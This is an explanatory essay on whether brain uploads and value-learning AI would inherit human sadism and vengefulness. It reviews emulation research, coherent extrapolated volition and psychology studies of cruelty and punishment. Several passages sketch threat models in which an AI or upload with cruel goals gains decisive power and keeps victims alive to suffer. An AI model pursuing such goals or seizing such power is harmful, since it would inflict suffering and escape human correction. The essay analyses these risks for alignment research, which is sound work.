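# Would uploads and AI systems that learn human values inherit human cruelty and vengefulness?

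## Uploads, extracted values and the human wish to hurt

Whole brain emulation and value extraction are two proposed ways of giving a powerful computer system human goals. With whole brain emulation, engineers would copy a particular person's brain into software in enough detail that the software thinks and acts as that person would. People often call the result an upload. With value extraction, an AI system would work out what to aim for by studying people's behaviour, statements, writings or brains.

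Uploads and AI systems that learn human values are appealing partly because nobody knows how to write those values down. An upload would already have the values of the person whose brain was copied, and a system that learned from people would not need a written list. But some people enjoy hurting others, and most people want at least some wrongdoers to suffer. An upload or AI system that faithfully reproduced human values might reproduce these desires too.

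### Copying a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) set out the standard form of uploading, which is to scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model of its structure, and run the model so that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

The scan destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians chemically preserve the dead tissue, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one under an electron microscope, which can show single synapses (the junctions between neurons). Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron through the stack, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram at the level of single synapses. A computer then simulates each neuron with equations. Simple ones add up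 the neuron's inputs and determine when it fires, while more detailed ones track individual ion channels. Researchers tune the equations until the model's activity matches recordings, ideally taken from the same brain while its owner was alive, because the wiring alone doesn't show how the neurons behave.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, using a database of low-level facts about it and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If they are right, engineers could run a copy of a vengeful person without knowing which of the brain's billions of parts make that person vengeful.

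Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes, and they call a model that only matches outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it does not.

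Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the work on animals is still at an early stage. The largest complete map by number of neurons is of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, published in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) says it took a decade-long partnership to make. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online summary of a longer report, says the largest piece of one anyone has mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It adds that no one has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any animal.

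Brain simulations have grown faster than brain maps. In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a model of an entire mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, running on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It ran 32 times slower than a living brain, which is fast for such a detailed model. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. It also cannot rewire itself as a brain does, and it omits neuromodulators, the chemicals that shift the state of whole circuits. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate.

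The boldest claim so far came in March 2026, when the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and showed the result walking, grooming and feeding in a virtual world. Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger and arousal are largely missing, and that the controllers that move the legs were trained separately on how flies walk. Two weeks later, a group at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination to walk too. The experiment, described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, suggests that a lifelike gait is poor evidence of a faithful copy of a brain. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded that the fly was not a full copy. The omissions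 matter here because a grudge depends on memory and arousal, and a model without either could not hold one.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes the newest human project. Stanford University plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. One of the main instruments is functional MRI, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider too coarse for emulation because it cannot resolve single neurons. By their definitions the model would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and it would draw on many people's brains. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the emulation of a human brain as "likely a few decades away".

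### Taking goals from people

Value extraction is any method by which an AI system infers its goals from people. The system might watch what people choose, ask them, read what they have written, or examine a brain directly. The language model trained on diaries is a small example. In all these methods, the goals come from the people studied rather than from the designers, who may not know in advance what those goals will be.

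The alternative is for designers to state values, goals or rules explicitly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the standard objection with a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks program a superintelligence with their own values and tell it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Any fixed list risks making its designers' mistakes permanent. It will probably also leave things out, and Arbital holds that only an analysis of human minds could complete it. That analysis would also find whatever else those minds contain, including wishes no designer would have listed.

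Extrapolation is meant to deal with some of this. It means working out what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wished to be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky argues that in an ordinary sense Fred wants box B, and that handing him box A does not help him.

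In a second story, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Suppose we could look inside Fred's mind and found that he simply hates Steve and made up the rest, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who does not hate. If Fred were extrapolated with less hatred, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the killing among the things Fred wants, though he grants that Fred might need a lot of education and argument before he agreed. This verdict depends heavily on Fred's own wish to stop hating. It is disputed whether extrapolation would also make someone without that wish kinder.

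Arbital lists three ways to extrapolate what a person wants: give them more knowledge of facts, more consideration of arguments, and better self-knowledge with some added self-control. In one of its examples, you may want revenge on the Capulets now, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations might persuade you to give it up, or it might not. A preference is reflectively stable if its holder would keep it after full information and careful thought, and it matters a good deal whether the wish to hurt is ever stable in this way.

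Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a very capable AI extrapolate the wishes of all living people and act where the results agree. The AI would stop people from being killed for raw materials if nearly everyone, on reflection, would object to it, but would leave pizza toppings alone if people would still differ about them. It would weigh how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an outcome than to bring one about. Nobody has computed a CEV, and according to Arbital the task is far too hard for a first attempt at building a machine intelligence. Writers sometimes use "a person's CEV" loosely to mean one individual's extrapolated wishes, without checking them against anyone else's.

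When people imagine a system with the wrong goals, the failure they usually have in mind is extinction. Yudkowsky writes of an AI that fills the solar system with paperclips, which would leave nothing alive to suffer. A worse-than-extinction outcome is a future with so much suffering that no future at all would have been better. It requires victims who are kept alive. An AI that wants paperclips has no particular reason to keep anyone alive, but an AI that wants someone to suffer does. Jim Buhler, an independent researcher who studies how such wishes might shape the long-term future, nonetheless writes in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* that he thinks it very unlikely by default that any agent would create astronomical suffering out of sadism.

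### One broken wrist, four motives

Suppose that Anna, a tennis player, breaks her rival Ben's wrist the day before a match. At least four different things could have led her to do what a bystander would see as a single cruel act. A good way to tell them apart is to ask what would have made her leave Ben alone.

Her motive may be sadism, which is wanting others to suffer for its own sake. She does not need to think Ben deserves the pain, and an injury that kept him off the court without hurting him would disappoint her.

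Or Anna may believe that Ben once got her banned for a year by lying about her, and want him to suffer because she thinks he deserves it, whether or not his suffering would deter him or protect anyone. This is a retributive preference. If Anna learns that someone else told the lie, she no longer has a reason to want Ben hurt, though she may now want the real liar hurt.

Perhaps Anna was late for practice, shoved Ben aside on the stairs and did not care how he landed. She did not want him to suffer, and she would not have hurt him if he had not been in her way. This kind of callousness is indifference to suffering rather than a desire for it.

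In the last case, Anna's cruelty is a means. She inflicts pain to make Ben, and everyone else on the circuit, too frightened to play well against her. If a bribe had achieved the same thing more easily, she would have paid it instead, perhaps with relief.

Real acts often have several of these motives at once. Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, warns against reading sadism into every ugly act. People who enjoy a bullfight may like the spectacle and lack sympathy for the bull without wanting it to suffer. One questionnaire that psychologists use to measure sadism includes humiliating others "to keep them in line", but people could do this purely as a means of control. He finds sadism much harder to explain away when people torture strangers in secret, or send flashing images to people with epilepsy hoping to trigger a seizure.

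Buhler, however, defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, even when that preference depends on a belief that the victim deserves it. By his definition, the Anna who wants Ben to suffer for his lie is a sadist too, even if she takes no pleasure in his pain and only thinks it fair. Buhler knows that this departs from common usage, but he chose it because a direct preference for suffering worries him most, whatever the reason for it.

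That is a reasonable choice for his purpose, but sadism and the wish for retribution are better kept apart when asking what uploads and extracted values would inherit, because they may respond differently to reflection. A retributive wish rests on the beliefs that this person did it, that he could have done otherwise, and that wrongdoing merits pain. New facts or good arguments might overturn any of these. Sadism rests on no such beliefs, so arguments may have less effect on it. But reflection could also remove sadism more easily than the wish for retribution. Someone who takes pleasure in cruelty may be ashamed of it and want to be rid of it, as Fred wanted to be rid of his hatred, while someone who wants a murderer to suffer may see that wish as one of the best things about them.

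### From a disposition to a future

A living person's wish to hurt does not cause large-scale harm by itself. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler names two conditions: agents with sadistic preferences have to exist, and they have to gain decisive influence. For uploads and extracted values, it helps to divide the path from wish to harm into five steps.

The inheritance begins with a disposition in a person, which a brain copy then has to preserve or a learning system has to pick up. The four motives matter at this second step, because a system that learned only from Anna's behaviour would have the same evidence in every case, a broken wrist, while a faithful copy of her brain would include the motive. The third step is reflection, which might remove the wish, leave it as it was or strengthen it. The fourth is combination with other people's wishes, where a majority could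 outweigh a cruel minority, or a rule could give wishes to harm no weight. Finally, the resulting system has to act, with enough power for its wishes to matter.

CEV includes all five steps, but some other routes skip one or more. An upload of a single person, running alone, doesn't combine its wishes with anyone else's, and it could gain power without having reflected on them. This is one reason the choice of whose brain to copy matters so much. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann have discussed using emulation technology to select against malevolent traits. A system that simply does what people ask for also skips reflection.

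Psychologists can measure cruelty and vengefulness in living people and observe whether people's views on punishment change with information or time to think. Researchers can also test what present AI models have absorbed from human writing. But they can so far only infer what a human upload would do, or what all of humanity would want on ideal reflection.

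## Sadism and malevolent personality: what the studies measure

Until fairly recently, most sadism researchers studied criminals, particularly sex offenders. Psychologists now also study what they call everyday sadism, ordinary people's enjoyment of cruelty that is neither criminal nor sexual. An AI system that learned from the general public would mostly encounter this form. The evidence for it comes from questionnaires and experiments that give people a chance to hurt something or someone.

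### Bugs, noise and tedious work

*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) reports two such experiments. In the first, the researchers told 71 psychology students, most of them women and about twenty years old, that the study concerned "personality and tolerance for challenging jobs". Each student had to choose one of four unpleasant tasks: killing bugs, handing bugs to an experimenter who would kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. Beside it, three live pill bugs sat in cups labelled with their names, Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The students did not know that a barrier kept the bugs away from the blades and that none were harmed.

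About 27% chose to kill, another 27% chose to help, a third chose the toilets and 13% chose the ice water. The students also filled in a ten-item sadism questionnaire, with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting", and the bug killers had the highest average scores. Each standard deviation of sadism roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill, with gender, fear of bugs and other dark traits held constant. Sadistic students were no less easily disgusted than the others, so low sensitivity to disgust does not explain the choice. High scorers who killed reported more pleasure afterwards than high scorers who did not, while killing made no difference to the pleasure low scorers reported.

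This evidence is weaker than it looks because the link between sadism and choice is imprecisely estimated and loses statistical significance without the controls for gender and fear of bugs. The 27% who chose to kill also shouldn't be read as the share of sadists, since Buckels and colleagues deliberately left out a neutral option because most people would have taken it. A student who hates cleaning toilets might pick the grinder without wanting a bug to suffer, which would be callous at most.

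The second experiment is harder to explain that way. Another 71 students played a reaction-time game against an opponent they believed was a student in another room. In each round, both players chose the strength of a blast of white noise, from zero to 90 decibels, and the winner could blast the loser for up to five seconds. The students could see that the opponent always chose zero, so they had no reason to retaliate or deter. Of the students, 32 could blast the opponent without extra work, while the other 39 had to earn each blast by counting the occurrences of a particular letter in a few paragraphs of nonsense text.

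Students who scored high on sadism, psychopathy or narcissism gave stronger blasts when blasting required no work. When it did require work, sadism was the only one of these traits that predicted how often students did the counting. The paper's most striking claim, that only sadists will work for the chance to hurt an innocent person, is based on this result. The correlation between sadism and working was significant at .40, but once Buckels and colleagues accounted for the other traits, the p-value rose to .08, above the usual threshold of .05. The degrees of freedom they report also imply that this test used only 27 of the 39 students. The claim may well be true, but a single marginal result in a sample that small is weak evidence for it.

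In the free condition, sadistic students also tended to turn the noise up after they learned that the opponent would not retaliate. This is more direct evidence about motive, because someone who was punishing a wrong, or attacking first out of fear, would have had reason to ease off.

### Pleasure that depends on the victim's pain

The best evidence that some people want others to suffer for its own sake comes from *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019), which reports eight studies with 2,255 people in total. More sadistic people were more aggressive, both towards those who had provoked them and towards those who had done nothing. This held after the researchers accounted for general aggressiveness, impulsivity and other dark traits. Sadistic people also felt better while being aggressive, and this pleasure explained much of the link between sadism and aggression.

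The sadists' pleasure depended on believing that their target had suffered. If they had only enjoyed winning, or making a loud noise, the victim's pain should not have mattered. A similar test separates the possible motives behind Ben's broken wrist, since the sadistic Anna would have been disappointed by an injury that did not hurt. But the finding does not quite rule out that the sadists enjoyed dominance. In *Sadism*, a review of the research, Foulkes (2019) points out that in sexual crimes a victim's distress also signals to the attacker that he is in control. The same could be true of milder cruelty.

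Chester and colleagues also found that the pleasure did not last. Sadistic people's mood got worse after the aggression, and Foulkes notes that this held even when the researchers controlled for how people had felt beforehand. Nobody knows why. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chester compares sadistic aggression to heavy drinking, which feels good for a while and leaves a hangover. He suggests that sadists may look for another victim to relieve the bad mood, as some drinkers treat a hangover with another drink.

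The comparison is a guess about what happens over weeks or months, which a single laboratory session cannot show. As late as March 2026, a longitudinal test of whether such pleasure promotes later aggression was lacking, according to *Aggression's Longitudinal Links With Forecasted (and Felt) Aggressive Pleasure* (2026), a three-wave study of 469 undergraduates. If Chester is right, some cruelty is a failed attempt to feel better, and a person could in principle lose interest in it by feeling better some other way.

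### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers in all these studies measure sadism by asking people how much they agree with a list of statements, but the lists don't all measure the same thing. The Comprehensive Assessment of Sadistic Tendencies distinguishes verbal cruelty ("I enjoy making jokes at the expense of others") from physical cruelty ("I enjoy physically hurting people"). Most other scales mix the two, so a relentless tease and someone who likes causing injuries may get the same total.

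Foulkes found at least one ambiguous item in most of the scales. One scale includes "I know how to hurt someone with words alone", which is true of nearly everybody. Another has a subscale for lack of empathy, which she considers closer to psychopathy than to sadism. Buhler raises a similar problem with "Watching a fist-fight excites me", an item in the Short Dark Tetrad scale. A boxing fan could agree with it and still hope nobody gets badly hurt.

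The two critics disagree about whether "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people" indicates sadism. Buhler lists it among statements that seem to him pretty solid indicators, while Foulkes says it has more to do with controlling anger or reacting to provocation. Buhler's reading fits his broad definition of sadism, which includes wanting people to suffer because they deserve it. But if sadism means wanting suffering for its own sake, Foulkes has the better case, because many people who agree with the statement probably want to hurt only the person who made them angry, and only until they calm down.

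Researchers disagree more deeply about whether sadism includes cruelty used to dominate others, or only cruelty that people enjoy. Foulkes limits it to enjoyment, partly because every definition includes enjoyment and partly because the two motives are so hard to separate: a man who says he hurts people for power may enjoy the power. That is a sensible way to keep research consistent, but it leaves open whether a sadist enjoys the power or the pain. The difference matters for inherited values because someone who enjoys power might be content with another form of it, while someone who enjoys other people's pain needs a victim.

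More precise questions seem to help. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* compared the Comprehensive Assessment with a new measure of "affective sadism". Participants read short descriptions of people causing emotional harm, then reported how they felt and whether they would do something similar. Scores on the Comprehensive Assessment correlated at .37 with willingness to inflict the harm but at only .13 with pleasure in reading about it. With affective sadism held constant, the Comprehensive Assessment did not predict this pleasure, though it did about as well as the new measure on descriptions of harm in general. So for emotional harm, at least, a standard sadism scale was better at identifying people who were willing to cause it than people who enjoyed it.

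People may also answer dishonestly. Foulkes reports that researchers distrust what sex offenders write about their own fantasies, since offenders are generally unwilling to admit them. Some researchers therefore use evidence from the crime scene. The Severe Sexual Sadism Scale lists eleven things an offender may have done, such as humiliating the victim, and four or more reliably go with a clinical diagnosis. Critics reply that a crime scene does not always show whether the attacker was sadistic or angry. Value extraction would have the same problem with honesty, since sadists may lie to a system that asks them what they want.

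### The rest of the dark traits

Sadism tends to occur together with three other malevolent traits, and psychologists call the four the Dark Tetrad. Foulkes defines psychopathy as involving antisocial behaviour and a lack of empathy, Machiavellianism as a willingness to manipulate and exploit people, and narcissism as grandiosity and self-importance. In three studies that Foulkes cites, sadism's correlations with the other three traits ranged from .29 to .61, so many people who are high in one trait are not especially high in another.

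The traits also seem to lead to different kinds of harm. Buckels and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe psychopaths as hurting people without qualms, but mostly to get something. Narcissists rarely hurt anyone unless their ego is threatened, and Machiavellians will not risk retaliation without a good enough reward. A person could have all three traits to a dangerous degree and still have no interest in suffering for its own sake. Such a person would be more inclined to Anna's callous shove and calculated intimidation than to her sadism.

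In practice, sadism and a lack of empathy are not clearly separate. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind* reports a study that linked psychopathy, and especially the emotional detachment that psychologists call coldheartedness, to pleasure in cruelty. A lack of empathy may remove something that would otherwise spoil that pleasure. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review, similarly suggests that people who lack empathy or think too highly of themselves can concentrate on their own pleasure at other people's expense.

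The dark traits overlap. In 2018, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed that these traits share a common core, which they call the dark factor of personality, or D. The statistical idea is the one behind general intelligence. A person's score on a scale for sadism, narcissism, psychopathy or any other dark trait combines a part that all the dark traits share, a part specific to that trait, and measurement error. D is the shared part. Müller-Boysen, Pirla and Pfattheicher write in *On the relation between boredom and social behavior* that D captures a large share of the differences between people on the more specific traits and reflects a general tendency "to maximize one's individual utility". Other studies have found that people with high D cheat more to get out of a boring task and share less money with strangers.

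Müller-Boysen and colleagues measured D in 3,568 people in Britain, using 16 statements rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.85, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Someone unusually dark by this measure, two standard deviations above average, would score 2.85, which is still slightly closer to disagreement than agreement.

D is useful for predicting who will behave badly, but a D score doesn't show which of the four motives is at work. The scale covers more than the plain selfishness that "maximizing one's own utility" suggests. One statement expresses a wish to make certain people suffer, even if it means joining them in hell. Someone who agreed with that would be willing to give up a great deal to hurt others. A selfish person and a hateful one could have the same D score, but a powerful system's goals would be very different depending on which person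 they came from.

### Boredom

Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* that circumstances matter a good deal to sadism, which would count against its being a fixed taste. Among 1,780 people surveyed, those who were often bored reported more sadistic tendencies. The same pattern appeared among internet trolls, soldiers and parents. *I enjoy hurting my classmates* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2023) reports it in schools too, with a correlation of .36 between boredom and sadistic acts.

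Correlations like these do not show which trait influences the other, so the 2021 paper also included four experiments, with 4,097 people, that made some participants bored. *People behave more sadistically when they're bored* (Young, 2022) describes one of them. The experimenters took away the phones of 129 people and put each person in a cubicle for twenty minutes with either a film of a waterfall, meant to bore them, or a documentary about the Alps. The cubicle also held three maggots in named cups and another harmless coffee grinder, which participants could use if they wanted. Only 13 people used the grinder, and 12 of them were watching the waterfall.

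Unlike the students who had to choose between bugs and toilets, these people could do nothing, and about 90% did. The motives of the 12 bored people who used the grinder are harder to interpret. The experimenters found that grinding went with feelings of pleasure or satisfaction, but people stuck in a cubicle watching a waterfall may have enjoyed it because it relieved their boredom.

In the online experiments, participants watched a dull or an interesting video and could meanwhile change another participant's payment. When they could either raise or cut the payment, boredom led to more cutting only among people who were already high in sadism. When cutting was the only change they could make, boredom had this effect even among people at the very bottom of the sadism scale. Pfattheicher and colleagues concluded that bored people were looking for excitement and novelty.

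A larger test, published in 2025, did not confirm much of this. Müller-Boysen and colleagues, one of whom led the earlier work, modelled their experiment on one of the online studies and registered their plan in advance. Participants spent five minutes watching either a motionless stone or two magicians. After two minutes, some could click on symbols that reduced a stranger's payment or on animal pictures that had no effect. Others could click to raise the stranger's payment, and a third group could do any of these. Each click cost the participant 10 pence of a 50-pence bonus.

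People who watched the stone were far more bored than the others, but not noticeably crueller. When the only choices were harming the stranger and clicking on animals, bored people made 0.39 harmful clicks on average and the others made 0.36, a difference that chance could easily explain. When helping was also an option, bored people made slightly fewer harmful clicks than the others, and both bored people and the others made at least three times as many helpful clicks as harmful ones.

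People with higher D more often paid to cut a stranger's income. Boredom may also have strengthened this tendency when helping was not an option, but the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers added back people who had failed attention checks or admitted to being distracted.

The 2025 experiment was not an exact repeat, because it measured D rather than sadism and made cruelty cost money, which could easily discourage somebody who only wanted a distraction. Together, the two papers suggest that boredom can push people into cruelty when it is free and easy, particularly if there is little else to do. There is only poor evidence that boredom makes ordinary people willing to pay to make a stranger suffer.

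### A lasting want or a passing reaction

Feeling slighted may matter more than boredom. In *Rage beneath the machine*, Burris, Burns and Garth (2025) ran three studies of pranks with 990 Canadian undergraduates. Earlier research had found that people who are sensitive to disrespect and brood on their anger get more pleasure from seeing the target of a prank come to harm. The target need not be the person who disrespected them. One explanation is that hurting a bystander improves the mood of someone who feels put down. If so, such a person wants to recover some status and uses the victim's pain to do it.

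People who don't score high on sadism can also take pleasure in aggression. In *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression*, Quansah and Gagnon (2023) review situations in which even very nonviolent people can enjoy it, such as when they take revenge on someone who has betrayed or rejected them, or when a soldier feels elated at killing for his country. A preference that appears only under these conditions is still part of the person, even though someone could know them for decades without seeing it.

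Other evidence suggests a more lasting disposition to enjoy cruelty, which appears early in childhood. *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a systematic review, describes a study of four- and five-year-olds quarrelling with their peers. Most looked unhappy when they became physically aggressive, but some looked happy, and those children went on to be more aggressive and to start more fights. This link did not depend on how cheerful a child was in general. Such an early difference between children seems unlikely to be only a reaction to the circumstances of the moment, although these observations cannot show whether the same children enjoyed cruelty as adults.

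*Sadism and Personality Disorders* cites another bug-grinding experiment, in which the researchers told people to start by grinding either one bug or five. Those who began with five showed more favourable changes in mood. The review presents this as support for the idea that people who repeatedly hurt others can get used to it and eventually come to enjoy it.

Very little is known about where sadism comes from or whether it can change. Foulkes reports that genes and brain differences play an important role in psychopathy, alongside influences such as abusive parenting. For sadism, she can only suggest how genes and upbringing might combine. A cruel parent might pass on genes that contribute to cruelty and also set an example of it, and a child's cruelty might provoke harsh punishment that makes it worse. Children who enjoy torturing animals have often suffered abuse themselves.

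The brain evidence she cites is just as weak. In one study, eight sexually sadistic offenders showed more amygdala activity than seven other offenders when looking at pictures of people in pain. The amygdala is involved in sexual arousal and many other processes, so nobody could use such a result to locate sadism in a scanned brain and remove it.

There is almost no research on treating sadism. Foulkes found case studies of two therapies for sexual sadism, both reporting some success, and a few small drug studies without control groups. She warns that one standard treatment for offenders, which teaches them to empathize with their victims, may be wrong for sadists because it draws attention to the suffering they enjoy. The warning also applies to any plan to make people kinder by helping them understand more fully what their victims feel. That understanding might move a callous person, but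 a sadist already pays close attention to the victim's pain.

Even a strong sadistic disposition does not determine what a person does. Foulkes cites a meta-analysis in which offenders who had been diagnosed with sexual sadism, or who had behaved sadistically, were no more likely than other offenders to commit another violent or sexual crime. Many people with sadistic fantasies never act on them with an unwilling person, and she suggests that those who do probably also have another weakness, such as poor self-control.

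A faithful brain copy would inherit both a lasting taste for cruelty and a tendency to react cruelly to boredom or insult, since it would react as the original did. The two would differ in how often the cruelty surfaced and how much it depended on the upload's treatment. A system that learned values from behaviour might mistake a passing reaction for a lasting taste. It might watch a bored man grind up a maggot and conclude that he values killing maggots, when another distraction, such as a crossword, would have satisfied him equally well.

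### How many people

The research does not give a clear figure for the share of people who are strongly sadistic. Sadistic traits vary continuously, from a fondness for embarrassing people to a fondness for torture, with no natural cutoff. Any percentage therefore depends on the scale used and on where the researcher sets the cutoff.

Most of the existing figures measure sexual interest in causing pain rather than cruelty. Foulkes cites a survey of 367 men aged 40 to 79 in which 21.8% reported sexual fantasies about causing pain. In a sample of 1,040 adults, 5.5% had engaged in sadistic sexual behaviour at least once. But outside prisons, people typically act on such wishes with a willing partner, and someone who wants their partner to enjoy it is not a sadist in the sense relevant here. Studies have attributed between 19% and 40% of sexual offenders' crimes to arousal at the victim's suffering,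 but sexual offenders are a tiny and unusual part of the population. The few studies that compare the sexes find sadism in women too, at lower rates than in men.

In one experiment, 13 of 129 people ground up what they believed were live maggots, though they had nothing to gain and could have sat still. Nearly all of them did so at least partly out of boredom. In another, British adults who had to pay to harm a stranger and could choose a harmless alternative made an average of fewer than 0.4 harmful clicks out of a possible five. Both results suggest that few people will go out of their way to cause suffering for its own sake, though cutting a stranger's payment by a few pence reveals little about who would enjoy torture.

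If, for illustration, one adult in a thousand were strongly sadistic, there would be several million such adults worldwide. They might have little influence on a system that averaged everyone's wishes. But anyone choosing a single brain to copy would need to know whether that person was sadistic, and the existing questionnaires would be a poor way to find out because most are easy to fake.

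## Why people want wrongdoers to suffer

Many people will go to some trouble to hurt a stranger who has cheated, but few will do so when the stranger has done nothing wrong. The wish to punish is much more common than sadism, so a system that learned its values from the public would be far more likely to pick it up.

But not everyone who wants punishment has a retributive preference. A man who wants a drunk driver jailed may only want to keep him off the road, or to frighten other drivers into staying sober. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* describes a thought experiment that removes both reasons. A serious criminal no longer needs to commit crimes, and nobody has to deter or restrain him. He reports regularly to a prison, where a crew films him in prison clothes so that the public believes he is locked up. He actually spends his days relaxing on a tropical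 island, and nobody will ever find out. According to the entry, many people still want him punished. Their reason must be something other than protection or deterrence. Researchers have tried to create similar situations in experiments.

### What changes a sentence

People asked why they punish tend to agree with every respectable reason they are offered, so their answers are not very informative. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) instead varied the details of a crime and observed how the sentences people recommended changed. Someone who wants to deter crime should punish more harshly when the sentence will get a lot of publicity, or when the crime is hard to detect, since criminals who expect to get away with it need a bigger threat to deter them. Someone who only wants offenders to get what they deserve should ignore both facts and consider how serious the wrong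 was and why the offender did it.

In the first study, 336 Princeton students each read about one offender. Some read about a man who embezzled from his employer, and others about a man who dumped toxic waste to increase his profits. In another version, every offender was an embezzler who either gave the money to the company's underpaid foreign workers or spent it on luxuries and gambling debts. The average severity of the punishment students recommended rose from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale when the offender deserved more blame. It hardly changed when the crime was harder to detect or the case was more public.

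A second study, with 329 students, found the same pattern. The students gave the milder offender three or four weeks in jail and the worse one a year. The researchers then asked 96 of them to sentence the same offender twice more, once thinking only about desert and once thinking only about deterrence. The average severity barely changed when they thought about desert (3.7 against 3.8), but rose to 4.8 when they thought about deterrence. The students raised it whether or not the crime was hard to detect, so they seem to have taken "deterrence" to mean little more than being tougher.

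Yet the students cared about preventing crime. In a third study, 351 students said how much a company should spend on catching an embezzler and on preventing similar crimes, and they favoured spending more on prevention. But they increased the prevention budget when the embezzler was greedy, not when his crime was hard to detect.

The students may not have understood how deterrence works. Carlsmith and colleagues had checked this with a separate group of 117 students, and 68% recognized that detection rates matter to deterrence. Even those students might not have worked out that a low detection rate calls for a longer sentence. The studies are therefore better evidence that desert affects the sentences people choose than that people don't care about deterrence.

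Two earlier experiments tested whether people punish to protect society from further crimes. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000) varied how likely an offender was to commit similar crimes again. People gave longer sentences for more serious offences, but the risk of reoffending made no difference. Carlsmith later asked 42 students to choose what they wanted to know before sentencing a criminal. The British Psychological Society reports that they were more likely to ask first about things relevant to retribution, such as harm and intent, than about publicity or the risk of another crime. Carlsmith told Science News that people don't seem to know why they punish.

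Aharoni and Fridlund (2012) ran the experiment closest to the tropical island case. As Rehren and Zisman (2022) describe it in *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, 47 participants read about a crime for which the usual practical reasons for punishment had little or no force. When participants defended their sentences with one of those reasons, the experimenters reminded them that it did not apply. Most admitted this and could not give any other reason, but still recommended punishment.

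Rehren and Zisman call the study suggestive but small and exploratory, and they point out that not every participant ran out of reasons. Some participants may also not have believed what they were told. A person can have no answer to the claim that an offender poses no danger and still suspect that he is dangerous.

Later research mostly supports the view that people punish for retribution. The editorial *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* (2022) introduces nine papers whose researchers registered their plans in advance. One of them, *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?* (Molho, Twardawski and Fan, 2022), repeated the first Princeton study in a new form with 308 people and got the same result. A meta-analysis of eight of the papers, excluding one whose design did not fit, found a small to medium effect in favour of retribution. German schoolchildren aged about nine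 were an exception: they rated retributive and practical punishments as equally appropriate. All the samples came from rich Western countries, and the editorial reports no known attempt to replicate the finding elsewhere.

### Paying to punish

People lose nothing by recommending a year in jail for an imaginary embezzler, so economists use games in which people have to pay to punish others.

In the best known of these experiments, Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), 240 students played in groups of four. Each player received 20 money units and could keep them or invest them in a common project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four players. The group gained 1.6 units, but the investor got back only 0.4, so a selfish player would invest nothing and profit from the others' investments. After seeing what everyone had invested, players could pay one unit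 to reduce another player's earnings by three.

The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two players met again, so a punisher could not benefit if the free rider behaved better next time. Even so, 84% of the players punished someone at least once in six rounds, and about three quarters of the punishments went from players who had invested more than average to players who had invested less. The option to punish also raised investment. In the final round, 39% of players invested everything they had when punishment was possible, whereas 59% invested nothing when it was not.

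Researchers have traditionally treated punishment in single-round games as retributive because the punisher has no later round in which to benefit (Funk and Mischkowski, 2022, *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*). But Fehr and Gächter's free riders knew that someone had punished them and went on to play with other people. A player who paid to punish them might have been trying to protect those people.

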